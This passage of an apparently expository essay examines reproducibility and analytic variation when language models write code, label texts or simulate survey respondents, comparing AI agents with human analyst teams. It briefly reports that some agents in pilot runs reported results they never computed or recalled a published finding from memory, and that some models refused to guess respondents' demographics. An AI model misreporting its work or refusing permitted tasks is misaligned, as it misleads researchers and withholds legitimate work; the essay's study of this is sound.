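| Did the analysis drop the 120 people? | Yes | Only if the researcher mentioned them | Yes |
| Did the researcher or the model decide this? | No | Usually | Usually |
| What was the reason? | Only if a comment gives it | Only if the researcher gave it | Sometimes, in the discussion |
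| Did the researcher ask for a particular result? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which other regressions came first? | Only if someone saved them | No | Yes, for that session |

The table shows whether each document answers the question. The transcript does best, but it is also the longest and the most likely to include confidential material.

### Testing prompts themselves

None of these experiments measured what a published prompt adds. Miske, Breznau, Alizadeh and their colleagues compared working with the original code to working from a description of the methods. Holtdirk and colleagues never supplied the code and varied only how much of the paper the model could read, and Bertran and colleagues supplied a team's documented specification. Unlike a methods section, which researchers write afterwards to tell readers what they did, a prompt is a request that is usually written before the work is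 finished and that the model may not follow.

A typical prompt probably determines the result less closely than a methods section does. For example, "Estimate the relationship, adjusting for age and income" gives less detail than most journals would accept in a description of a regression. But some prompts are more detailed than a methods section. The notes that Alizadeh and colleagues gave their agents specified columns and codes that are missing from the published article, so someone with those notes could get closer to the original analysis than someone with only the article.

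Researchers could test how prompts affect regeneration by repeating the five-level experiment on about fifty recent studies in which a model wrote the code and the researchers who ran them kept their prompts. They would add one level where a new agent receives the data and the original prompts, and another where it also receives the methods section. If the agents matched the published estimates about as often with the prompts as with the code, prompts could replace code that authors had lost or couldn't share. The results so far suggest that the agents would match the sign and significance of the estimates much more often than their exact values.

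That experiment wouldn't show what a prompt adds when the code is already public, because running the code alone would reproduce the numbers nearly every time. A second experiment would have to measure how well people review the work. Researchers could take the same fifty studies and plant an error in half of the scripts, for example by making a script drop people who should be kept under the prompt's instructions. They would then randomly assign experienced reviewers to receive the code and data, the code and data with the prompts, or the full transcript, and record how many errors each group found, how many false alarms it raised and how many hours it spent.

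If reviewers with the prompts and code caught many more of the planted errors than reviewers with the code alone, journals would have a good reason to require prompts alongside code. If they caught no more, the main reason to require prompts in such studies would be to expose researchers who had asked the model for a particular result.

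## When the model labels or generates the data

In the home-working survey, a language model labeled each written answer by whether it complains about workload. Unless the researcher published the model's replies, anyone rerunning the script has to query the model again, and its provider may have withdrawn it.

The prompt also matters more here than in a study where the model only wrote the code, because that code contains the choices behind an estimate, while a column of ones and zeros doesn't show what counted as a complaint. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, compare prompting a model to conducting a survey, where the wording, order and layout of the questions can change the answers. Readers need the prompt to interpret the workload column, just as they need the question in an opinion poll to interpret the percentages.

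### From one comment to a coefficient

Suppose a respondent who works from home wrote, "My manager messages me at nine at night." The script sends this comment to the model with the yes-or-no question about workload. The model might give "yes" a probability of 55% and "no" 45%, since the complaint could be about the workload or the manager. At temperature zero the software picks "yes", and the script records it as a 1 in the data file.

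The researcher then wants to know whether people who mostly work from home complain about workload more often. A common method is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βx

Here p is the probability that a comment is a complaint, and x is 1 for people who mostly work from home and 0 for everyone else. If the two groups complain equally often, β is zero.

Suppose each group wrote 320 of the comments, and careful labelling by hand would find 96 complaints from the home workers and 80 from the others. Then β = log(96/224) − log(80/240), or about 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.18. The estimate is 1.4 times its standard error, which is not significant. Suppose also that the model agrees with the hand labels except that it wrongly counts eight of the home workers' comments, like the one about late messages, as complaints. The home workers now have 104 complaints, β rises to 0.37,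 and the ratio of β to its standard error rises to 2.1. The article reports a significant difference, although the model labelled almost 99% of the comments correctly.

If the model had made this mistake on eight comments from each group, it would have made twice as many errors, but β would be 0.24 and the conclusion would not change. Errors matter most when they are related to the variable under study. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives the example of a model that looks for harmful side effects in patients' records. The comparison is unbiased only if the model's error rate is the same for treated and untreated patients.

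Anyone who sent the published prompt to the same model would probably get the same eight errors. They would have reproduced the data, but the conclusion would still be wrong.

### Different labels from equivalent prompts

Reiter and colleagues tested how much the labels depend on details that few researchers would think worth reporting. They had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using the same definitions throughout. They varied whether the model answered the two questions together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. They ran each of the 12 resulting designs three times on every model.

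They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The median kappa was 0.91 when they repeated the same design on the same model and 0.76 when they changed the design. The estimated share of tweets containing hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design.

People's labels also depend on the design of the task, so Reiter and colleagues compared the models with people who had labelled the same tweets under five versions of the instructions. The estimated shares typically varied by about 3 percentage points between versions for the people and by 5 to 6 points between designs for the models. The comparison is rough because the models' designs didn't vary the same things as the people's instructions.

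A reader needs more than the instruction to regenerate a model's labels. Sending tweets six at a time lowered the average share labeled offensive by 5.9 points, yet a paper could print its full definition of offensive language without mentioning the batching. Publishing the program that assembles the prompts would show how the tweets were batched.

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that labels also change between prompts with the same meaning, mainly in tasks that call for interpretation, and argues that researchers should test a prompt the way they would calibrate a scale. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), one model's estimate of the share of texts opposed to abortion was 37.1% with a prompt that stressed safety and 53.9% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Both prompts were reasonable, but both estimates were far below the human labellers' figure of 67.5%.

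### LLM hacking

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such differences lead to wrong conclusions. They call it "LLM hacking" when a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings produces an incorrect finding, intentionally or not.

They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They wrote or borrowed at least five plausible prompts for each task and ran them on 18 models at temperature zero, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses a researcher might have, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They used the same kind of regression as in the survey example, ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of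 model labels, and checked whether the results agreed on significance and direction.

Their overall error rate averages how often the model's labels show a significant difference when the human labels don't, and how often they miss or reverse a difference that the human labels show. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 31%. Its labels showed a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, missed 32% of the differences in the human labels and reversed another 4%. The smallest models had rates of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% that Baumann and colleagues got by assigning labels at random.

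Accurate labels did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. In one task, a model and prompt scored 96% on a standard measure of accuracy but led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Wrong conclusions were also no less common in tasks where the human labellers agreed closely.

These rates depend on how Baumann and colleagues defined an error. They counted it as a wrong conclusion if the human labels gave a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels gave 0.06, although the two estimates might be almost identical. Error rates approached 70% when the p-value was close to 0.05. On the other hand, the researchers removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than real ones. Current models may do better than the older ones they tested, but Reiter and colleagues included GPT-5.4, and its labels also changed with the design.

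Similarly, Yang and colleagues studied fourteen published articles and found that different models agreed only moderately on the labels. They also found that the choice of model sometimes changed which results were significant (cited in *The signal is the ceiling*, 2026).

Baumann and colleagues also examined what a researcher could achieve by deliberately choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68.3% of those with a real difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. Any large search would turn up some false positives. If each of the 90 combinations of 18 models and five prompts had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would occur 99% of the time. When the researchers kept only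 the seven best models, at least one combination still produced a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses.

### What human labels add

The most direct protection is to have people label some of the texts. When Baumann and colleagues used 100 human labels and no model labels, about 10% of the tests with no real difference came out significant, compared with 30 to 38% when they used the model's labels uncorrected. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower than for any method that used a model.

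Researchers can also use the human labels to correct the model's. Suppose the model marks 40% of all the survey comments as complaints. The researcher reads 100 comments chosen at random and finds 33 complaints where the model found 41. The model overcounts by 8 points in the sample, so the corrected share is 32%. Similar corrections exist for regression coefficients. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, favour this approach because it requires no assumptions about how the model works. The researcher only has to choose the texts at random, or at least with known probabilities, and label them consistently.

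The correction makes estimates less precise. Baumann and colleagues found that it reduced false positives to about the expected 5%, but could raise the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, recover much of the lost precision by combining labels from several open-weight models.

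*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts typically need to label only 5 to 10% of the texts. That seems too few for a small study. For the survey it would mean at most 64 comments, and if the model and the researcher disagreed on a tenth of them, the correction would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, which is more than the 5-point difference between the two groups. The researcher could instead read all 640 comments in an afternoon or two.

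### Simulated respondents

Some researchers also have the model answer surveys in place of people. They describe a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old woman who goes to church every week, and record its reply as that person's answer. These simulated respondents are called silicon samples. An invented person has no correct answer, so researchers can judge the replies only by comparing them with those of real people.

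In a well-known 2023 test of the idea, Argyle and colleagues took real answers to the 2016 American National Election Studies survey, hid one answer for each respondent, and asked GPT-3 to fill it in from the others. They then measured how strongly each pair of questions, such as church attendance and party, was related in the real answers and in the model's. The two sets of measurements correlated at r = .72, which suggests that the model had captured much of how these traits are related.

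Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (*Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*), repeated this study in 66 ways, using 500 of the respondents. Cummins varied the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, how much information it received about each person, and whether that information was given as an interview, a short biography or a list. All of these choices are defensible. The correlation ranged from r = .23 to r = .84, with a median of .58.

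Only 53 of the 66 versions gave a result, because some models refused to guess a person's age, gender or race. Some of the 53 had very few complete respondents, in one case only six, but among those with at least 100, the correlations still ranged from .23 to .78. Without the questions about age, gender and race, all 66 versions gave a result, and the correlations ranged from .01 to .86.

The published result was therefore better than the typical version, but Cummins doesn't claim that Argyle and colleagues chose it for that reason. The prompt closest to theirs also gave the lowest correlation when Cummins used it with Llama 3.3 and less information about each person. Someone who reused the published prompt with a newer model could easily conclude that the method doesn't work.

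Cummins suggests choosing the prompt and model using half of the real respondents and testing them on the other half. In the election survey, the version that did best on the first half scored .88 on that half and .80 on the second. The same approach failed in a smaller study with 85 people and two psychological scales. The chosen version matched the correlation between the scales almost exactly in the first half, but in the second half it gave −.02 when the true figure was .36. A researcher may therefore need a lot of human data to check the simulated data, and could often just analyze the human data instead.

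### A published prompt may be one of many

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that researchers can try far more combinations of prompt, model, settings and method of turning replies into data than they publish. Researchers also usually revise a prompt after reading the first outputs, and they should, because a prompt may, for example, lead the model to mistake late messages for a heavy workload.

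Researchers can revise a prompt by comparing the model's labels with hand labels, which improves the measurement. If they instead check the regression after each change and stop when it turns significant, they are doing what Dell and Rambachan call "p-hacking in the form of measurement choice". The published prompt could be the same in either case.

Showing that other models give similar labels isn't a strong defence, according to Dell and Rambachan. Companies train their models on overlapping text and in similar ways, so the models tend to make the same mistakes.

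The traditional remedy for p-hacking is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect the data. It works poorly here because the texts and the model already exist. A researcher can try fifty prompts in private, preregister the one that works, and then run it again as though for the first time.

### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way around this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. Researchers develop their prompts on current models, then preregister the complete procedure, including the prompts, the settings, the statistical test and a rule for replies that don't fit the format. They also preregister which future models will qualify, and run the analysis on the first qualifying model released afterward. They can't tune their prompts to that model because nobody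 outside the company developing it can use it before its release.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. They assume that none were, because the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day is lower about half the time, so a researcher who claimed that a treatment between the two days had reduced eating would be wrong. Thomas and colleagues ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and counted a "hack" whenever a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

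In the review task, 17 of the 23 hacks (73.9%) didn't work on the next model released. In the diary task, 32 of 44 (72.7%) didn't. The researchers also followed their own procedure, preregistering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven combinations that had worked as hacks on the previous model, only one worked on Grok.

The diary figure is less impressive than it looks. If a model's answers were coin tosses, it would pick the second day at least 53 times out of 100 about 31% of the time. A hack would then fail on the next model about 69% of the time by chance alone, which is close to the observed rate. A conventional significance test would require 59%, and only two of the combinations in the diary task reached that. The result mostly shows that a hack that works by chance on one model usually fails on the next. That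 is still useful, because researchers who try many prompts and keep the best are often relying on chance results.

Some prompts, however, bias several models in the same direction. One prompt in the review task described AI detection as a promising approach and pushed all five OpenAI models from GPT-5 Chat to GPT-5.4 over the 3% threshold. A researcher who limited the qualifying models to OpenAI's could have preregistered this prompt several times and got the desired result each time. The prompt worked much less often on other companies' models, which supports Thomas and colleagues' advice to include several providers.

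The main drawback is the wait. For someone who preregistered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait for the next model was about 10 days, but it would be longer with fewer providers. The researcher also can't choose the model. Using the next model doesn't seem to make real effects harder to detect. When Thomas and colleagues altered the diary data so that the second day really was lower, the next model detected the difference about as often as the same model did on a second try.

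Preregistration doesn't make the labels correct. If the next model also labels late messages as complaints about workload, the preregistered estimate will be wrong too. Researchers could still preregister several versions and report only one, although registries try to catch near-duplicates. Thomas and colleagues argue that correcting estimates with human labels doesn't prevent p-hacking, but preregistration doesn't replace those labels, so a careful study would use both.

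### What saved outputs secure

Researchers can save every reply the model gives. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a study of the heat that cities produce, describes an archive of the model's inputs and outputs, the model's name and every version of the prompt. It treats the saved outputs as the definitive record of each run.

Software can do most of the record-keeping. LLMR, a package for the statistics program R, can log each request with its reply, its timing and the model version that the server reports, according to LLMR's *Reproducibility and cost*. It can also leave out the text of requests and replies, which helps protect confidential survey answers but prevents outsiders from checking the labels.

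With the saved replies, anyone can reproduce the published coefficient after the model is gone. They can also find mistakes in how the replies were turned into data. If the model answered "No, but he is clearly exhausted" and the script coded the comment as 0 because it found the word "no", a reader can decide whether that code is right.

Saving a model's replies doesn't make its labels correct. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran the open-weight model Gemma 4 three times on a set of political advertisements. It scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 on a measure where 1 is perfect, so its performance was almost perfectly stable but fairly poor. To check whether labels are correct, readers have to read some of the texts themselves. For the survey, they could take 50 comments from each group, label them without looking at the model's answers, and see whether the model overcounts complaints from one group.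 They need the texts as well as the labels to do this. When a model simulates survey respondents, there are no texts to reread, and readers can only compare the saved answers with a real survey.

### Comparing the safeguards

Nobody has tested these safeguards against each other on the same data. Researchers could assemble about sixty sets of texts that experts have labelled in full, half with a real difference between two groups and half without. They would give the texts, without the labels, to several hundred social scientists and offer a bonus for a significant result to imitate the pressure to publish. One group of scientists would publish its final prompt, and a second would publish every prompt it tried and all the outputs. A third would label 200 random texts by hand and correct its estimates, and a fourth would preregister an analysis to run on the next model. Independent reviewers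 would say which findings they believed.

Baumann and colleagues' results suggest that the group with hand labels would report the fewest false differences but miss more of the real ones. It is harder to predict whether reviewers who saw only the final prompt would be better at spotting false findings than reviewers who saw no prompt. If they weren't, journals would still need the prompt to define the variable, but they couldn't rely on it to catch false findings.

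Simulated respondents need a different test because models may have seen published survey results in training. Researchers could finalize their prompts and models before a large survey begins, deposit the simulated answers, and compare them with the real ones when the survey is finished.

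## How much analysts vary, human and AI

If the researcher with the home-working survey labels all 640 comments by hand and gives the file to several colleagues, the colleagues will probably still disagree about what it shows. Researchers measured this kind of disagreement among human teams years before agents could do analyses, and their figures are the fairest baseline for AI analysts. If agents given the same prompt disagree about as much as people given the same research question, a published prompt specifies the analysis no better than the question would.

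### Human teams with the same data

In the soccer study, which Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published in 2018, 20 of the 29 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, according to Balaji and colleagues, so one team estimated that darker-skinned players had 11% lower odds of a red card than lighter-skinned players, and another estimated that they had nearly three times the odds.

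In 2022 Breznau and colleagues published a larger study, in which 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each team designed its own test. The estimates ran from strongly negative to strongly positive, and only 8 of 72 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. Breznau and colleagues recorded the choices they could identify behind each analysis, such as which countries it covered. These choices explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and about 95% remained unexplained.

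The teams' results weren't necessarily random, because a regression of estimates on choices usually gives each choice one average effect, which can be zero even when the choice matters. Suppose leaving part-time workers out of the survey raises the estimate by 0.1 for analysts who count days at home and lowers it by 0.1 for those who use a yes-or-no variable. If analysts split evenly between the two measures, the average effect is zero, although leaving out part-time workers always changes the result. Variation caused by small steps that nobody recorded would also be left unexplained.

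In finance, Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test the same six hypotheses on the same trading records. The spread between the teams' results was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. Menkveld and colleagues called this spread the "nonstandard error".

Studies like these may overstate how much analysts vary, because organizers tend to pick questions on which experts disagree. Aczel and colleagues tried to avoid this by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They took one claim from each study and gave it, with the original data, to at least five analysts, who each worked independently and reported one main result. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

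Of the reanalyses with a comparable effect size, 34% came within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's d, and 57% came within 0.20. The conclusions matched the original more often, with 74% of reanalyses supporting its claim, 24% finding no effect or reaching no clear conclusion, and 2% finding the opposite effect.

For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst reached the original conclusion. If each reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree for only about 22% of claims (0.74⁵), so some claims must be considerably more robust than others. All the analysts reached the original conclusion for nearly half of the claims from experiments, but for less than a third of those from observational data, which usually leave analysts more choices. A survey like the one on home working falls in the less robust, observational group.

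Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the differences, since analysts who rated their statistical expertise highly came no closer to the original results, though few rated themselves low. Effect sizes in the reanalyses tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original articles. The original authors may have favoured large estimates, the reanalysts may have favoured small ones, or both may be true.

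The true spread could be larger or smaller than Aczel and colleagues found. Five analysts can't cover all the defensible approaches, and access to the original article may have drawn them toward its method. But some may have wanted to find a different answer. The sample also leaves out studies whose data the organizers couldn't obtain or whose results they couldn't reproduce in a first check.

### A multiverse of 24 specifications

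Recruiting analysts is slow, so a single researcher can instead run a multiverse analysis by listing the defensible options for each choice and trying every combination. Suppose the survey researcher wants to know how many points satisfaction rises, on the 0–10 scale, for each extra day a week at home. Three ways to treat income, two to treat part-time workers and four to adjust for age make 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 specifications. The estimates in the table are invented. Each has a standard error of 0.03, so an estimate of 0.06 or more is significant.

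| Income | Part-time workers | Age in years | Age in bands | Age and age squared | No age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the regression | Included | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Left out of the regression | Excluded | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Missing values filled with the average | Included | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Missing values filled with the average | Excluded | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
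| People with missing values dropped | Included | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| People with missing values dropped | Excluded | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

A specification curve plots the same results. It sorts the estimates from lowest (0.01) to highest (0.14), and a panel underneath marks the options that produced each one. Here the eight specifications without income would cluster at the high end, so a reader could see that the choice about income matters more than the choice about age.

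All 24 estimates are positive, with a median of 0.06, and 13 are significant. Those 13 aren't separate pieces of evidence, because they come from the same people. To test the whole curve at once, the researcher can shuffle the home-working column, which breaks any real link with satisfaction, run all 24 specifications on the shuffled data, and repeat this about a thousand times. If the shuffled data rarely produce at least 13 significant positive estimates, chance is a poor explanation for the original curve.

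The result still depends on which options the researcher includes. Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that most multiverse analyses don't justify the alternatives they include, and that without careful selection a multiverse can become an analytic "black hole". In the survey, better-paid people might both work from home more and like their jobs more. The eight estimates that don't adjust for income would then mix the effect of home working with that of pay, and the researcher should remove them. Removing them leaves 5 of 16 estimates significant, instead of 13 of 24, and lowers the median to 0.045.

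One could also argue against adjusting for income. If people who work from home get fewer raises, low pay is one of the ways home working affects satisfaction. Adjusting for income would then hide part of the effect, and the other 16 specifications would be doubtful. Counting significant results can't settle whether to adjust, because that depends on what the researcher believes about cause and effect.

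In reply to Del Giudice and Gangestad's objection, Heyman and colleagues (2025) suggest having independent raters judge which options are equivalent. Simonsohn and colleagues, who developed the specification curve, had already proposed in 2020 that researchers include only specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. *When AI Analysts Disagree* uses agents to apply these criteria to ten published studies from a management journal. One agent listed 1,857 options, and another, working separately, rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. In three studies, the original authors' main result relied on an option rated invalid.

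Most of the accepted specifications kept the direction of the published effect. But in eight of the ten studies, fewer than half of the accepted specifications kept both the direction and the statistical significance. In several of these studies, the screening agent had chosen a stricter way of computing standard errors, so the loss of significance partly reflects one agent's judgement about method.

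That judgement can be wrong. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), a co-author with medical expertise examined ten cases in which an alternative proposed by AI appeared to change a published finding. In two of the five cases from one agent, the change appeared substantial, but the alternatives were probably less defensible than the original choices. The other three cases, and four of the five from a second agent, only slightly qualified the papers' conclusions.

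### Agents in place of teams

Bertran and colleagues ran a many-analysts study with AI agents, using two Claude models and two open-weight Qwen3 models. The agents analyzed the soccer data, a randomized trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Bertran and colleagues chose in advance which quantity the agents would estimate, since analysts who choose their own may disagree only because they are measuring different things.

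For the election data, the question was whether people who watch more TV news hold policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely. Some estimates were positive and others negative, even among runs that had passed an audit. The runs differed in how many variables they adjusted for, what type of regression they used, and how they computed standard errors and combined surveys from different years.

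Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the full transcript of each of the 4,946 runs across the three datasets to look for serious faults, and 3,303 runs passed this audit. The audit was necessary because some agents in pilot runs had reported results they never computed, and others had repeated the published soccer finding from memory. The failure rate ranged from 18% for Sonnet's own runs to 48% for one of the Qwen models. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, or the audit may have been too lenient on Sonnet's runs.

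Bertran and colleagues' figures overstate the variation a researcher would see from one neutral prompt, because two of their five prompts told the analyst to look for support. Cui and Alexander repeated a neutral prompt, so their results are a better guide to that variation. Bertran and colleagues also note that agents may overlook approaches that people would take, but they didn't measure how much the two sets of approaches overlap.

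### Agents and people on the immigration question

Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the question that Breznau and colleagues had given to 73 teams, and compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen teams. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, Codex 359 and the 20 human teams 342. In all three groups, most of the confidence intervals included zero. Two of the 20 Claude Code runs and three of the 20 Codex runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, a similar rate to the human teams (8 of 72).

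To compare methods, they recorded 174 possible choices for every estimate and measured the similarity of each pair of analyses with the Jaccard index. This is the number of choices the two analyses share, divided by the number that appear in at least one. Suppose one survey script counts days at home, adjusts for age and drops people with missing incomes, and another does the same but fills in the missing incomes. The scripts share two choices out of four, so their similarity is 0.5.

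| Pair of analyses | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Two by Codex | 0.70 |
| Two by human teams | about 0.45 |
| Two by Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| One by Claude Code, one by Codex | 0.55 |
| One by Codex, one by a human team | 0.45 |
| One by Claude Code, one by a human team | 0.38 |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the methodological diversity of the human teams and that Claude Code exceeded it. That is true of the number of specifications, but when diversity is measured by similarity, Codex's analyses were much more uniform than the human teams' and Claude Code's were about as varied. The two agents' analyses were also more like each other than like the human teams', even though the agents came from competing companies. No two analyses from different groups were identical, across roughly 857,000 pairs.

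The agents varied less than the human teams on some choices and more on others. The first four rows below give the share of human teams or runs that used each option in at least one estimate. The last three give the share that mentioned each option in their written plans.

| Option | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 13 countries in the 2014 article | 25% | 50% | 30% |
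| Eastern European countries | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All available countries | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| A multilevel model that groups people by country and year | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| A comparison of several sources of immigration data | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeating the analysis with one country left out each time | 0% | 90% | 25% |
| A regression designed for ranked answers | 0% | 90% | 40% |

People varied more than the agents did in which countries they studied, and the agents planned more checks. Some of the difference in checks may come from the documents, because the agents wrote formal research designs, while the human teams ran many specifications they hadn't listed in their plans.

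Claude Code's main regression usually included both the number of immigrants already in a country and the number arriving, whereas none of the 342 estimates from the sampled human teams came from a main model with both. Either approach is defensible, but a researcher who accepted Claude Code's default might not realize that none of these teams had used it for their main model.

Fifteen influential choices explained 22% of the variation among the estimates within a Codex run, but only about 2% within a human team and 1% within a Claude Code run. A list of choices is therefore more likely to explain why two estimates from the same Codex run differ than why two from the same human team or Claude Code run do.

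This comparison covers one question, and the agents could search the web. They could have found the published study, its data and its list of choices, which would make their analyses look more like the human teams' than they would on a new question.

### Six questions about financial markets

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave an agent built on GPT-5.2 the same task as the 164 teams in the finance study, and ran it 158 times. The task was to estimate how much six features of the market changed per year, using data on 720 million trades in a contract tied to the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large European companies. The table gives the spread of the estimates in percentage points, for the middle half (25th to 75th percentile) and the middle 80% (10th to 90th).

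| Feature of the market | Middle half, agents | Middle half, humans | Middle 80%, agents | Middle 80%, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 4.2 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Realized spread (a measure of trading costs) | 8.4 | 7.5 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Clients' realized spread | 5.9 | 5.9 | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Share of client trades made with market orders | 4.1 | 0.8 | 120.2 | 2.5 |
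| Clients' trading revenue | 4.5 | 21.4 | 11.5 | 248.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that agents generally vary less than human analysts. The middle 80% of the agents' estimates was narrower on five of the six questions. In the middle half, the agents varied less on three questions, the same on one and more on two, so much of the difference is in the extremes. Serafin Grundl's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, whose abstract appeared on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2026), similarly reports that agents and economists reached similar median estimates, but more of the economists' estimates were extreme.

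Huang and colleagues compared the choices behind the estimates to find out why the estimates differed. For market efficiency, they tracked seven choices with 1,440 possible combinations. All 158 agents fitted a straight-line trend over time, as did 36% of the human teams. Most of the other human teams averaged the relative change from one period to the next. About a third of the human teams trimmed or capped extreme values, and none of the agents did.

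The agents may have left the extreme values alone because they never saw any. The trading records are confidential, so the agents received only a description of the files and wrote code that the researchers ran on their own computers. The agents saw error messages when the code failed, but they couldn't browse the data as the human teams could.

Some of the human variation was also undesirable. About a third of the teams measured market efficiency daily. Huang and colleagues explain that when a team averages day-to-day relative changes and compounds them over a year, the result is biased downward, sometimes by thousands of percentage points. Almost no agent used daily data, and none averaged relative changes. The agents' estimates on this question varied less partly because they avoided this bias.

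*When AI Analysts Disagree* put six similar questions to 150 Claude Code agents, which could read trades and quotes for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, a US share index. When asked whether trading volume had grown, agents that measured it in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right, because the share price changed over the period. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variance between the agents.

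Every agent fitted a trend, as all 158 GPT-5.2 agents had done for market efficiency. The request for an average change per year may have encouraged this. But Huang and colleagues gave their agents the same instructions as the human teams, and most of those teams chose another method.

Other choices depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet used autocorrelation (how far one price change predicts the next), while all the agents running Claude Opus used a variance ratio, which compares price movements over short and long periods. To measure trading volume, 60 of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, compared with 34 of 35 Codex agents in a follow-up test. As a result, the middle half of the volume estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points for Claude and 1.7 for Codex.

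Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread in the agents' results almost unchanged. When the agents read the five top-rated reports, the spread shrank by 80 to 99% among those who settled on the same type of measure. But on trading volume, 87% of the agents who had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those who had used shares switched to dollars. The researchers attribute the convergence largely to imitation.

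### What this means for researchers with an assistant

With AI, a researcher who would once have tried five specifications can easily try fifty. The average Claude Code run on the immigration question produced 53 estimates. The experiment with 150 finance agents cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while the human study it imitated took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. But if thousands of researchers accept the defaults of the same few models, their published analyses will probably become more alike.

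The evidence fits a change in the source of variation better than an increase or decrease alone. Choices that used to depend on an analyst's training now depend on the model, and changing from Sonnet to Opus can change the measure used in nearly every run. A published prompt without the exact model name would omit the cause of that difference. Even with the name, readers would have to run other models to find out which choices were specific to that model.

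An agent's habits also affect how much readers can learn from repeated runs. A researcher who had asked only Codex about trading volume would have reported a narrow spread and might have called the estimate robust. This supports Cui and Alexander's advice to use models from at least two providers. Using two providers isn't a complete safeguard, since the GPT and Claude agents both preferred trends.

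The same problem affects the m-value, which measures how unusual an analysis is compared with a pool of analyses by agents. Miao and colleagues found that 13.5% of the human analyses of the immigration question fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' pool. Selective reporting by the human teams would produce such an excess, but so would a pool that left out approaches people use, such as the country selections that agents rarely made.

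A model that can read the paper it is checking may also be less independent than a human colleague. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, the model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the original ones and at only 0.11 with those of human reanalysts, who also had the article but could depart from it.

All of these agents worked alone. Researchers working with an assistant can reject its suggestions, notice an odd sample size or ask for another method, and their analyses could vary more than the agents' or less than the human teams'. Many social scientists don't yet delegate analyses to agents. In an Anthropic survey in early 2026, 20% of respondents used a coding agent more than once a week, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to take part.

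The closest experiment with people assisted by AI is by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026). *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* compared the three kinds of team at checking whether published social science results could be reproduced. Assistance gave people no measurable advantage, and the assisted teams found fewer major errors than the human-only teams. AI working on its own reproduced 37% of the results.

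People checking a published number all have the same target, unlike people choosing an analysis, so the experiment can't show whether assistants make people's estimates more or less alike. It does give a reason to doubt that people will catch the model's errors.

### An experiment with assisted researchers

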